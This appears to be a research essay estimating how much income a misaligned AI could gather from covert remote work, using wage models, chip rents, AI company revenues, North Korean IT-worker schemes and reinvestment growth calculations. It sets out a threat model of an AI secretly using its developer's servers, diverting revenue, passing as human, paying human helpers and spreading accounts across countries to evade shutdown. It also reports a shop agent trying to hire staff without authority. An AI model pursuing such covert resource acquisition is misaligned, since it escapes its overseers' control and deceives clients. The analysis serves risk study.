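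| σ | Fall in pay with 3 times as much remote work | Fall in pay with 100 times as much | Output with 100 times as much | Total pay for remote work with 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 99.98% | 1.5 times | down 98% |
| 1 | 52% | 95% | 4.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 4 | 14% | 29% | 26 times | 71 times |
| 10 | 6% | 11% | 31 times | 89 times |

In Barnett's conservative scenario (top row), the economy is 50% larger, but remote workers, human and AI together, earn almost nothing, so an AI would struggle to live on its wages. The extra income goes to people who do in-person work, which has become scarce relative to remote work.

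A reply from March 2025 argues that Barnett's optimistic result is far too high, mainly because σ need not stay the same as remote work multiplies. Its example has an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, both of which need some remote and some in-person work. At first the economy adapts easily by buying more accounting and less bricklaying. But accounting also needs some in-person work, and the limited supply of it holds output back once remote work is abundant. In one version of the example, σ starts at about 10, yet output levels off at only 2.3 times its original level. In another, output grows about 50-fold even though neither firm can replace much of its in-person work.

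The reply also disputes the evidence. The tasks that went remote in 2020 were the easiest to do remotely, so they show little about other tasks, and government spending supported output at the same time. The reply adds that 0.5 is not a safe lower bound, because studies of how industries use one another's products often find values much closer to zero.

The first objection is convincing for a thousandfold increase but matters less here, because even 300 million copies working around the clock would only about triple the world's remote work. The reply's versions with the same mix of firms give similar results for small increases and diverge for larger ones. The doubts about the pandemic evidence matter more, because tripling remote work could lower pay by anywhere from 6% to 81%, depending on the current value of σ.

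The copies would also need equipment, buildings and other capital, directly or through their clients. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) considers AI that can do physical work as well and models output as A × L^a × K^b, where L is all labour and K is capital. If a is 0.6, roughly labour's share of income, ten times as many workers with the same capital would each earn 60% less. The earlier price formula gives the same drop when e is 2.5. Barnett thinks AI could also speed up construction and invention enough to keep wages high for many years. But doubling a railway network takes much longer than doubling the supply of chips, so wages could fall first.

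### Which grows faster

Economists usually expect a larger workforce to find new things to do, which keeps wages up. They also expect manufacturers to make more of a product when demand is high, which brings its price down. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Steven Byrnes points out that human-level AI is both a workforce and a product, so the two expectations conflict.

Byrnes argues that the supply of AI labour and the demand for it would both keep growing, and that the price at any moment would depend on which was ahead. Companies would make more chips when AI labour was expensive, and entrepreneurs, many of them AIs, would find new uses for it when it was cheap. Byrnes thinks this would lead to an economy that more than doubles every year, but does not say in the essay whether supply or demand would grow faster. A commenter adds that the answer could differ between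 markets, so AI labour might be cheap in translation but still expensive in engineering.

Demand has grown faster than capacity over the past year. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that its marketplace handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, up from 5.4 trillion in a week a year earlier. Agents sent 79% of the November tokens, compared with 19% in December 2025. The marketplace's weekly total grew about 46-fold, while the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that Li measured. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because one marketplace can grow by winning customers from others and because agents reread their own work many times.

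AI companies' revenues are a better measure of what clients will pay. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $105 billion a year by August, 3.5 times the rate at the start of the year. That would pay 2.1 million copies $50,000 each. This revenue is about 20 times what clients spend on the two freelance platforms, but less than 1% of the $15 trillion needed to pay 300 million copies the same amount. If revenue kept growing fourfold a year, roughly its pace in 2025, it would reach $15 trillion in another three and a half years.

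Prices have fallen during this growth, but not nearly enough to cancel it out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet its revenue rose by 47%. Some of that rise came from better models and new customers, so the 47% figure can't be used to calculate e.

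### Whether clients could use so many workers

A 2022 response to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* questioned whether anyone could use hundreds of millions of new knowledge workers arriving within about a year. Its author doubted that people know how to manage such a workforce, or that it would be much use outside certain industries. Research does not produce income until someone has built and tested a product, obtained regulatory approval and found buyers. Much of that involves physical work or waiting for other people, and more researchers may not speed it up.

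The objection applies most strongly to the idea that copies would get rich from inventions. A translator or bookkeeper gets paid on delivery and doesn't need a factory or a clinical trial. Even inventions could bring in some money early, since a company with valuable designs could borrow against them or sell shares, as noted in the response. Human-level copies could also manage one another, which would relieve people of much of the supervision.

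Clients would still have to decide what to buy and change how they work. Recent evidence suggests that some can do this quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers each paying over $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its established customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, judging by the retention figure in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo 2026). But these clients were buying software access from a well-known company, which is easier than assigning work to millions of new contractors.

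Slow adjustment means that e in the price formula is low at first and higher later. An AI that added copies gradually could avoid some of the fall in pay that it would cause by releasing 300 million at once, when buyers had barely begun to find uses for them.

### Why chip rents would rise towards what chips can earn

So far the running cost has stayed fixed while pay changed, but it would rise if copies were very profitable. Suppose an H100 could run five copies, as in Epoch AI's median estimate, and each copy earned $100 an hour. The chip would bring in $500 an hour, while renting it cost $2.95 an hour at the end of November. Anyone with access to the model would want more chips and would bid up the rent until most of the profit went to the chips' owners.

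In the long run the same link between chips and wages works in the other direction. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power can do every kind of work and keeps growing without limit. If it takes α units of computing to do one person's work, employing that person frees α units for something else. With A as the value of a unit of computing, competition sets the person's wage at

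**wage = A × α**

If an H100 does the work of five people and rents for $2.95 an hour, each person's work is worth 59 cents an hour. If chips are so scarce that the work still pays $30 an hour, an hour of the chip's work is worth $150. People who do work that isn't worth automating earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost. Wages stop growing while the economy continues to expand, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing.

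Restrepo also gives a preliminary account of how an economy might get there. If AI can do the work but chips are scarce, the value of computing starts high and falls gradually as people build more chips. If chips are plentiful and AI's abilities are the bottleneck, the value of computing can jump when AI gains a new one. The first human-level AI might cause such a jump, since it would suddenly give existing chips a much better use.

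An operator that rents its chips could therefore earn the generous case's $100 an hour with $2 in running costs only temporarily. A long rental contract might protect that margin for a year or two, but the chips' owner could raise the rent when the contract ended. An operator with a much better model than its rivals could also keep more of the margin, because the rent would depend on what rival bidders could earn.

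*Why compute might get 10x more expensive* estimates that an H100 that could run one human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the spot price used in the essay and nearly ten times the November price. The estimate counts only one engineer's annual salary, although a copy running all year would work more than four times as many hours. The essay raises the possibility that 10 million extra engineers would reduce what each one was worth, but doesn't settle it.

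Rents have begun to move this way. SemiAnalysis' *AI value capture* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract is 40% above its October 2025 low. Large amounts of computing cost much more if they are available soon. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* puts their price at up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with about $12 billion at ordinary rates. It estimates that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips, so at the highest price, the chips' owner would receive up to half of the revenue.

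### What AI companies collect per chip-hour

The revenues of AI companies offer a check on how much a chip can earn per hour. No company publishes this figure, but it can be estimated from revenue and the number of chips in use.

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion from July to September 2026. It was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 5 million by the end of 2026. If growth was steady, Anthropic had roughly 3 million during the quarter, which amounts to 6.6 billion chip-hours. It therefore collected about $2.60 per chip-hour, or about $5 per chip-hour of inference if it used half its chips for inference.

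Anthropic's spending is roughly consistent with this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, or about $1.50 per chip-hour. That is at the bottom of the $1.50 to $2.50 range that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives for Anthropic's costs in 2024. If the average cost was $2.50, Anthropic had fewer chips than the estimate assumes and collected about $8.50 per hour of inference.

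The same method gives about $2 for OpenAI, which was earning just over $40 billion a year in August and probably had around 4.3 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI serves far more free users.

Two estimates from the chip industry are somewhat higher. In *Revenue per megawatt*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt, or about $6 per chip-hour at Epoch AI's figure of 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. SemiAnalysis also estimates revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt, or about $25 an hour for each of the newer chips and $10 an hour per H100-equivalent. This second estimate comes from a simulation of selling tokens generated at realistic speeds, so it shows what a well-run cluster could earn, while the other figures are closer to what companies have collected.

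| Basis | Revenue per H100-equivalent-hour of inference |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about $2 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about $5 to $8.50 |
| Patel's highest figure for Anthropic | about $6 |
| SemiAnalysis' simulation | about $10 |
| Cautious case, one copy per chip | $2.63 |
| Cautious case, five copies per chip | $13 |
| Generous case, one copy per chip | $100 |
| Generous case, five copies per chip | $500 |

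Anthropic's revenue is within the range of the cautious case and OpenAI's is slightly below it, but both are at most a tenth of the generous case. This is partly because current models are not human-level, and much of their work is answering questions that nobody would hire a person to answer. AI companies also mostly sell tokens, so the buyer keeps any difference between the price of the tokens and the value of the finished job. An AI that sold finished work could keep some of that difference, but it would have to find clients and bear the cost of rejected jobs.

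Better models can raise these figures quickly. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, including for research, rose from about 69 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully. It fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, based on You's spending figure. Rijo reports that $5 billion of Anthropic's computing spending that quarter went to short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Even one of the industry's best-funded buyers, with rapidly growing sales, had to accept a lower margin to get more chips at short notice.

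## How much of the income a misaligned AI would control

An AI company's revenue belongs to the company, however many copies did the work. A misaligned AI can use only the money it can decide how to spend, so estimating its budget takes one more term:

**AI's own budget = number of copies × net margin per copy × s**

Here s is the share of the surplus that the AI can spend on its own goals. If s is 0.01%, a million copies give the AI no more to spend than 100 copies whose income it fully controls. That is about $86 million a year in the generous case and $550,000 in the cautious case.

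The value of s depends mostly on who runs the copies.

| Situation | Who receives the money | Who can cut it off | Share the AI could direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer runs the copies | The developer, or a customer who sells the work | The developer | None by right, only what it can divert |
| The AI pays for its own computing | Whoever controls the account | Clients, platforms, payment companies and the seller of the computing | Nearly all of what arrives |
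| People act for the AI | Those people | The same companies, and the people themselves | What is left after the people take their cut |

### Copies that a developer runs

The first row has by far the largest populations. The half of OpenAI's chips that might be serving users at the end of 2026 could run about 17 million copies, at five per H100-equivalent. An AI renting the same capacity would need about 3.5 million H100s, which would cost $90 billion a year at the late-November price of $2.95 an hour. That is close to the $105 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in August.

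Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies are in the first row too. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the company that develops the AI runs them, partly to make money. Multiplying their number by a wage therefore estimates the company's revenue. However much the company earns, the AIs still have to get property that people can't shut down, which Karnofsky treats as a separate problem.

A tiny share of such a large income would still be a lot of money. If 300 million copies each brought in $50,000 a year, one dollar in every 100,000 would come to $150 million a year. Nobody knows what share an AI could divert without the company noticing, and it could be zero.

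An AI inside a company might find computing time more useful than money. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could appear to be hard at work for the company while using its servers for their own purposes. If 17 million copies spent 1% of their time this way, that would equal 170,000 copies working full-time, and renting chips for that many would cost about $880 million a year. The AIs would have to hide this from the people who run the data centres, but they wouldn't need clients or bank accounts. Such an AI would probably not get most of its resources from paid remote work.

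### Copies that pay for themselves

An AI that pays for its own computing has an s close to 1, but it starts with few copies and can add more only as it earns. The client pays a platform, the platform pays into an account, and the AI uses the account to pay for tokens or chips. Any company in this chain can stop the money, and an AI has no legal standing to sue a client who refuses to pay or a bank that freezes a balance.

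How easily someone could stop such an AI depends partly on how it gets its inference. If it buys tokens from the developer of a closed model, the developer can stop it by closing one account. If it runs open weights on rented chips and the rental company cuts it off, it can move to another company, provided it has money elsewhere to pay.

### Copies with people acting for them

Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit human allies because people can hold accounts, sign contracts and appear in court, and any servers and buildings they rent for an AI would officially be human property. The drawback for the AI is that the money would officially be human property too.

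A helper who controls the account can walk off with whatever is in it. Suppose the helper gets a share g of the monthly income, the account usually holds b months of income, and the helper expects the arrangement to last n more months. Leaving aside loyalty and threats, staying honest pays only if

**g × n > b**

If the account holds one month's income and 20 months are left, the helper needs more than 5% of the income. If it holds two months' income and a year is left, the helper needs more than about 17%. A helper who expects to be arrested soon needs a larger share because they expect fewer months of income.

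An AI could also control income legally if someone openly set up a business and let it make the decisions. It would lose less money to frozen accounts and would not need to disguise itself, but it would direct the money only as long as the owner allowed it.

### Losses between finished work and spendable money

The AI would receive only part of the money that copies earn outside a developer's company. The formula for the net margin counts most of the losses in either u (the share of running time that is billable) or f (the share of the payment that goes to fees and losses).

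| Loss | Effect |
|---|---|
| Identity checks | Lower u, because nobody pays for the time they take |
| Platform and payment fees | Raise f |
| Disputes after the client has accepted the work | Raise f |
| Frozen accounts | Raise f, and lower u while a new account finds clients |
| Payments to human helpers | Raise f |
| Payment delays | Leave u and f alone, but tie up money |

A copy that loses its account can lose more than the balance, because a new account has no reviews. Suppose a copy spends 500 running hours looking for its first clients and is fully booked after that. Then u is 0.9 if the account lasts 5,000 hours, but only 0.5 if it lasts 1,000. The cautious case's u of 0.25 corresponds to losing the account after 667 hours, or about four weeks of continuous running.

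How much income the AI loses to account freezes depends on how long it leaves money in the account. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone freezes the account, and each payment stays there for a month, the AI loses roughly 10% of its income on average. If it spends each payment within a week, it loses about 2%.

A delay in payment by the client does not change the margin, but the copy has to pay for its computing while it waits. If computing costs $2 an hour, a copy that waits 30 days needs $1,440 to cover that time. A longer wait also slows growth.

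Several small losses can add up to the f of 0.3 in the cautious case. If a platform takes 10%, payment charges take 3%, freezes take 5% and helpers get 10% of the remainder, the AI keeps about 75% of what clients paid, so f is 0.25. If the platform takes 20%, f rises to 0.34. These percentages are illustrative, but paying helpers has a real precedent.

### North Korea's remote workers

Thousands of North Korean programmers hide their identities to work remotely for foreign companies, because UN sanctions bar other countries from letting them earn income there. Like an AI earning money to cover its own costs, they can do the work but can't openly collect the pay, so they rely on other people to receive it.

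The fullest official figures come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that tracks breaches of the sanctions. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of these workers were abroad in early 2025, mostly in China, and another 450 to 1,200 were in North Korea. It puts their 2024 revenue at $350 million to $800 million, slightly less than the year before. The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives a figure of nearly $800 million.

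Yearly income per worker is revenue divided by head count. The last row uses the upper end of a UN panel's 2023 estimate of 3,000 to 10,000 workers abroad.

| Number of workers | Income each, if revenue was $350 million | Income each, if revenue was $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,450 | $241,000 | $552,000 |
| 3,200 | $109,000 | $250,000 |
| 10,000 | $35,000 | $80,000 |

MSMT also reports that workers abroad earned an average of $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. Those in North Korea may have earned about as much. At that rate, 3,200 workers would bring in $384 million, which is near the bottom of the revenue range. Reaching $800 million would take nearly 6,700 workers, or substantial income besides ordinary pay. Around $120,000 a year per worker therefore seems the most plausible figure, though individual incomes vary widely. One manager set his workers monthly targets of $3,500 to $100,000.

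A more recent case suggests somewhat lower pay. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that six workers whom the Treasury sanctioned in October had together earned at least $750,000 since 2025. If they worked from the start of that year, they averaged at least $68,000 a year each.

The workers control very little of this income. MSMT reports that they generally have to give half of what they earn to their organisation and further cuts to the government, partners and superiors. They may keep as little as 5–10%, which is $6,000 to $12,000 of $120,000. Financially, they are in much the same position as AI copies run by a developer.

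### Helpers, seizures and prosecutions

US court cases show what some of the helpers received. In the largest, Christina Chapman of Arizona charged the North Koreans $176,850, Fortune (2025) reports. Her scheme involved more than 300 companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The Justice Department announced guilty pleas in Georgia and Florida in November 2025, and its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) describes a case in Massachusetts. The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) covers the latest case, in Ohio.

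| Case | Revenue | Companies | Revenue per company | Known pay of US helpers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, July 2025 | over $17 million | over 300 | about $57,000 | $176,850 (1%) | 102 months in prison |
| Georgia, November 2025 | $1.28 million | not given | not given | about $59,000 (5%) | three guilty pleas |
| Florida, November 2025 | $943,000 | over 64 | about $15,000 | over $89,000 (9%) | one guilty plea |
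| Massachusetts, April 2026 | over $5 million | over 100 | about $50,000 | nearly $700,000 (14%) | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Ohio, October 2026 | about $3 million | over 70 | about $43,000 | not given | an indictment |

Helpers in the United States received between 1% and 14% of the revenue. These shares exclude payments to people in other countries who moved or exchanged the money, so the full cost of collecting it was higher. It would probably be higher still for anyone starting now. Chapman's fee came to about $21,000 for each year of her sentence, and a helper who knew that in advance might well ask for more or refuse.

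The revenue per company also suggests that many of the jobs were short. At $50,000 per company, a worker who must bring in $120,000 a year needs more than two new employers a year, and the time spent finding them lowers u.

The authorities recovered little of the wages. In nationwide actions in June 2025, the Justice Department seized 29 financial accounts, but these held only tens of thousands of dollars, at most 2% of the revenue in the related Massachusetts case. Chapman had to forfeit $284,000 that was due to go to the North Koreans, or 1.7% of her scheme's revenue. The $600,000 forfeited in Massachusetts was the helpers' own pay. The department also announced in November 2025 that it was seeking more than $15 million in cryptocurrency, but that came from thefts by North Korean hackers, not wages.

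The schemes in these cases brought in about $27 million over several years, while the trade as a whole brought in at least $350 million in 2024 alone, so prosecutors can have reached only a small part of it. But the schemes they did reach lost their helpers, who were imprisoned. The October 2026 actions also led to charges against 14 people and the seizure of about 187 devices, according to the Justice Department (2026).

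A government can do little about workers in a country that will not act against them. One of MSMT's member governments told China about four groups of North Korean IT workers there in 2024, and China did not indicate that it had done anything. MSMT notified 35 countries before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), which covers all kinds of North Korean labourers. An AI could be even harder to act against, since its accounts, clients and chips could all be in different countries.

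### How far the comparison carries over to AI

An income of $120,000 a year comes to $60 an hour if the North Koreans work 2,000 hours a year, or $30 if they work 4,000. Both rates are more than ten times the $2.63 an hour that a copy collects in the cautious case. This suggests that a capable worker with steady jobs can earn much more than the cautious inputs imply, even when it has to work covertly.

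An AI might earn less, for several reasons. The official revenue figures may include money that isn't pay. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) says IT workers may also take part in financially motivated cybercrime, and Greig mentions extortion and the theft of company documents. MSMT calls its head count conservative, and if it missed many workers, the true income per worker is lower. The workers are also backed by a state that can pay to set them up and wait years for the returns.

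Perhaps more importantly, the North Koreans' employers believe they are hiring people and pay human salaries. A client who knows that a worker is an AI can compare its fee with the price of tokens. An hour of work that costs $10 in tokens from OpenAI will not sell for $60 unless the seller adds something, such as finding the right approach or taking responsibility for the result. An AI that wanted human pay might have to pass as human, and would then face the same risks of exposure as the North Koreans.

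Other differences favour the AI. North Korea has to train each programmer, while an AI can add a copy for the price of running it, and the copy can work around the clock. The North Korean workers also earn what they do even though several governments have spent years trying to stop them. An AI might have an easier time at first, before employers and the police learned what to look for.

Even a very successful AI of this kind would run far fewer copies than an AI developer could. North Korea's revenue from IT workers in 2024 would be enough to rent between 14,000 and 31,000 H100s for a year, which is less than 0.1% of the world's AI chips. At five copies per chip, that is roughly 70,000 to 155,000 copies. That many workers would be a large organisation by human standards, but OpenAI could run more than a hundred times as many copies.

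### Trials in which AI agents handled money

Researchers have also given AI agents small businesses to run. Most of the published results are from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

Vending-Bench, a simulation that the AI safety company Andon Labs introduced in early 2025, gives a model $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. The model has to order stock, set prices and keep track of deliveries over a run of more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But every model went badly wrong in some runs, for example by misreading a delivery date, and rarely recovered.

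The models did not have to pay for their own tokens. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 20 million tokens would have cost between $60 and $300, so the model's average profit of $1,700 would have covered the bill. But the profit was in simulated dollars from simulated customers, who never tried to cheat the model.

In spring 2025, the AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, gave four agents a computer each and about a month to raise real money for charity. They raised roughly $2,000. This money came from donations, so it is weak evidence of what the agents could have earned by working.

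Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a closer test, because the customers were real and many of them tried to take advantage of the AI. In the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI was good at finding suppliers but lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the AI to run such a business.

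The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item. It could also take payment before ordering, which reduced its losses to dishonest customers and the delay in getting paid. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weekly losses became rare as the phase went on.

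Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The second agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks this agent shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Copies managing one another's money could have the same problem.

The shop's revenue was small. In one message the chief executive gave the quarter's revenue target as $15,000, of which the shop had taken $2,649.20 so far. Meeting the target would have brought in about $7 for each hour of the quarter, or about $3.40 after paying for stock at the 50% margin the chief executive demanded. That would cover a running cost of $2 an hour, but not the wages of the people who delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

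Claudius also had little control over what it earned. Anthropic gave it no way to make payments, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. Claudius mistook a vote on the chief executive agent's name for an election to the job, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won. The people overseeing the project had to step in and give the job to the agent they had already chosen. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, but gave up when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

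## How fast earnings could grow by reinvestment

If an AI spends its surplus on running more copies, the growth rate of its money depends on the return per cycle, R, and a delay, T. T is the time between paying for computing and being able to spend the client's payment for the resulting work. It includes the job itself, the client's review and any time the platform holds the payment.

### Growth with rented computing

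If the AI rents computing by the hour and reinvests everything, it has R times as much money after each delay, so

**money after t days = starting money × R^(t ÷ T)**

**doubling time = T × ln 2 ÷ ln R**

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a delay of 30 days, the generous case has an R of 50 and doubles its money about every 5 days. The money would really arrive in jumps, so $10,000 would become $500,000 after 30 days, $25 million after 60 and $1.25 billion after 90. The formula smooths out the jumps and reaches $1 billion at about day 88. The cautious case, with an R of 1.31, doubles about every 77 days and takes about three and a half years to reach the same amount.

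Both figures ignore limits on how much work clients will buy and how many chips the AI can get. Anthropic's sales give some idea of how fast revenue can grow in practice. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about one quarter in early 2026, doubling roughly every two months. That is slightly faster than the cautious case and about a twelfth as fast as the generous one. A small seller can grow faster in percentage terms than a large one, but it would have to keep growing that fast for a long time to reach a billion dollars.

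Payment terms can change these doubling times considerably. If clients paid within a week, the AI's money would double in little more than a day in the generous case and in 18 days in the cautious one. Long rental contracts would slow growth because they require part of the price in advance. SemiAnalysis' price index assumes that a customer pays a quarter upfront on any contract of three months or more. If the AI had to sign one-year contracts on those terms, at the same hourly price, its money would double in about 10 days in the generous case and about 200 days in the cautious one.

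### Growth with purchased chips

An AI that buys chips has to earn back their price before it has gained anything. The payback time in hours is

**chip price ÷ (copies per chip × amount collected per copy per hour − power and hosting per hour)**

If a chip costs $30,000, runs one copy of the AI, and needs $0.30 an hour for power and hosting, it pays for itself in 12.5 days in the generous case and in about a year and a half in the cautious one. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an H100 can perhaps do about as much computation as a human brain, which fits the assumption of one copy per chip.

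The $30,000 is close to the current price of an H100. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, found listings between $25,000 and $35,000 in July 2026, not including the server, networking or cooling. Newer chips cost more. Invezz's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch* (2026) puts an eight-chip B300 server at about $550,000 in the United States, or $69,000 a chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newest chips costs up to $8.8 million, or $122,000 a chip.

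| Chip | Price per chip | Payback, generous case | Payback, cautious case | Copies needed to match a $30,000 H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,000 to $35,000 | 10 to 15 days | 1.2 to 1.7 years | 1 |
| B300 | $69,000 | 29 days | 3.4 years | about 2 |
| Vera Rubin | $122,000 | 51 days | 6 years | about 4 |

The payback columns assume one copy per chip and $0.30 an hour, so they overstate the payback time for newer chips, which can each run more copies. If a B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, it pays for itself slightly sooner than an H100. The number of copies per chip affects payback time more than the choice of chip. Running five copies on a $30,000 H100 cuts payback in the cautious case from a year and a half to about 14 weeks.

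In the cautious case, an owner running only one copy per chip would make more by renting the chip out, because the late-November rent was more than the copy earns.

Purchase prices are still rising. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that the increases apply to systems shipping from early 2027. Payback times would lengthen in proportion. But a buyer may recover much of the purchase price through resale. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites an H200 system in China that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 and was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use.

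If chips arrived at once and clients paid at once, an AI that spent all its income on chips would double its stock in 0.69 of the payback time. That would be 9 days in the generous case and about a year in the cautious one. With B for the payback time and D for the total wait, both in days, the daily growth rate g is the solution of

**g × B = e^(−g × D)**

If clients take 30 days to pay and chips take 90 days to arrive, D is 120. The doubling time rises to about 48 days in the generous case and, proportionally less, to about 450 days in the cautious one. When chips pay for themselves within two weeks, an AI spends most of its time waiting for deliveries, so it would do far better to rent chips than to buy them.

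### What would limit growth

Finding clients would probably be the first limit. On the generous path, the AI sells 5,000 hours of work in the first month, 250,000 in the second and 12.5 million in the third. At the Remote Labor Index's average of 28.9 hours per project, that is 173 projects in the first month, about 8,700 in the second and about 430,000 in the third. Even the first month would be hard for a newcomer with no reviews. By comparison, the number of Anthropic customers paying over $100,000 a year doubled about every 100 days in the year to September, even though Anthropic did not have to hide its identity.

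An AI that found clients quickly enough would run out of work on the freelance platforms. Clients spend about $417 million a month through Upwork and Fiverr. On the generous path, the AI's sales would equal 6% of that amount in the second month and three times that amount in the third. On the cautious path, sales would take more than three years to reach that level. To keep increasing its earnings, the AI would have to win contracts directly from companies, which usually takes longer and involves more checks.

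The supply of chips to rent can change within months. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Prices were a poor guide to availability, because providers of on-demand chips seldom change their listed rates. SemiAnalysis' combined H100 index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 an hour from October 2025 to March 2026, even though on-demand H100s had sold out by February. An AI with money to reinvest might therefore have been unable to rent more chips.

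By December, GPUs had become easier to rent. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis data showing that rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. Buyers could book 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply.

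SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rents to new capacity rather than weaker demand. Over 600 megawatts is coming from an Nvidia programme, and a new US export rule has left about 300 megawatts in need of other tenants. At Epoch AI's figure of 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, these together come to about 850,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 4 million copies at five per chip. SpaceX plans to add up to 3 gigawatts, though it is also looking for chips to rent for its own models. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, says rents are still rising steeply for large clusters with fast connections and falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 chips. Copies doing separate jobs don't need a large cluster, so an AI selling remote work could use the smaller, cheaper ones.

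Pay would fall as the copies took a larger share of any one kind of work, and R would fall with it.

The chance of detection grows with the size of the operation and also builds up over time. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that someone discovers the AI and shuts down everything it has. It would have a 73% chance of reaching $1 billion on the generous path, but only a 1% chance on the cautious path, because it would have to stay hidden for three and a half years. Slow growth is therefore much easier to stop than fast growth, even if the authorities are equally competent. With a monthly risk of 1%, the cautious path would succeed about 65% of the time. Spreading the money and copies over many accounts and countries would make a complete shutdown less likely, but the AI would lose some of them more often.

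### A path from one copy to 100,000

An example between the two cases shows how growth that starts out exponential levels off. Suppose that a copy costs $2 an hour and at first collects $6, so R is 3. It sells its work in a market worth $2.6 billion a year, about half of what clients spend through Upwork and Fiverr. That is as much as 50,000 such copies would collect at the original pay. If clients' total spending stays the same as work gets cheaper, the return with N copies running is

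**R = 3 ÷ (1 + N ÷ 50,000)**

Each month's income pays for the next month's copies. A copy costs $1,440 to run for 30 days, and the surplus is what the copies collect beyond that cost.

| Month | Copies if pay never fell | Copies as pay falls | Return per cycle | Surplus from that month's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | $2,900 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 3.00 | $26,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 3.00 | $230,000 |
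| 6 | 729 | 724 | 2.96 | $2.0 million |
| 8 | 6,561 | 6,157 | 2.67 | $15 million |
| 9 | 19,683 | 16,400 | 2.26 | $30 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | 37,100 | 1.72 | $39 million |
| 11 | 177,000 | 63,900 | 1.32 | $29 million |
| 12 | 531,000 | 84,200 | 1.12 | $14 million |
| 14 | 4.8 million | 98,000 | 1.01 | $2 million |
| 16 | 43 million | 99,800 | 1.00 | $0.2 million |

The two paths are almost identical for the first half-year, so the AI's early growth would not show where it would stop. Growth then slows within a few months, and the number of copies levels off at 100,000, when R reaches 1 and all the income is spent on computing.

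The surplus is largest at about 37,000 copies, when it would pay for nearly 27,000 more working on whatever the AI wanted.

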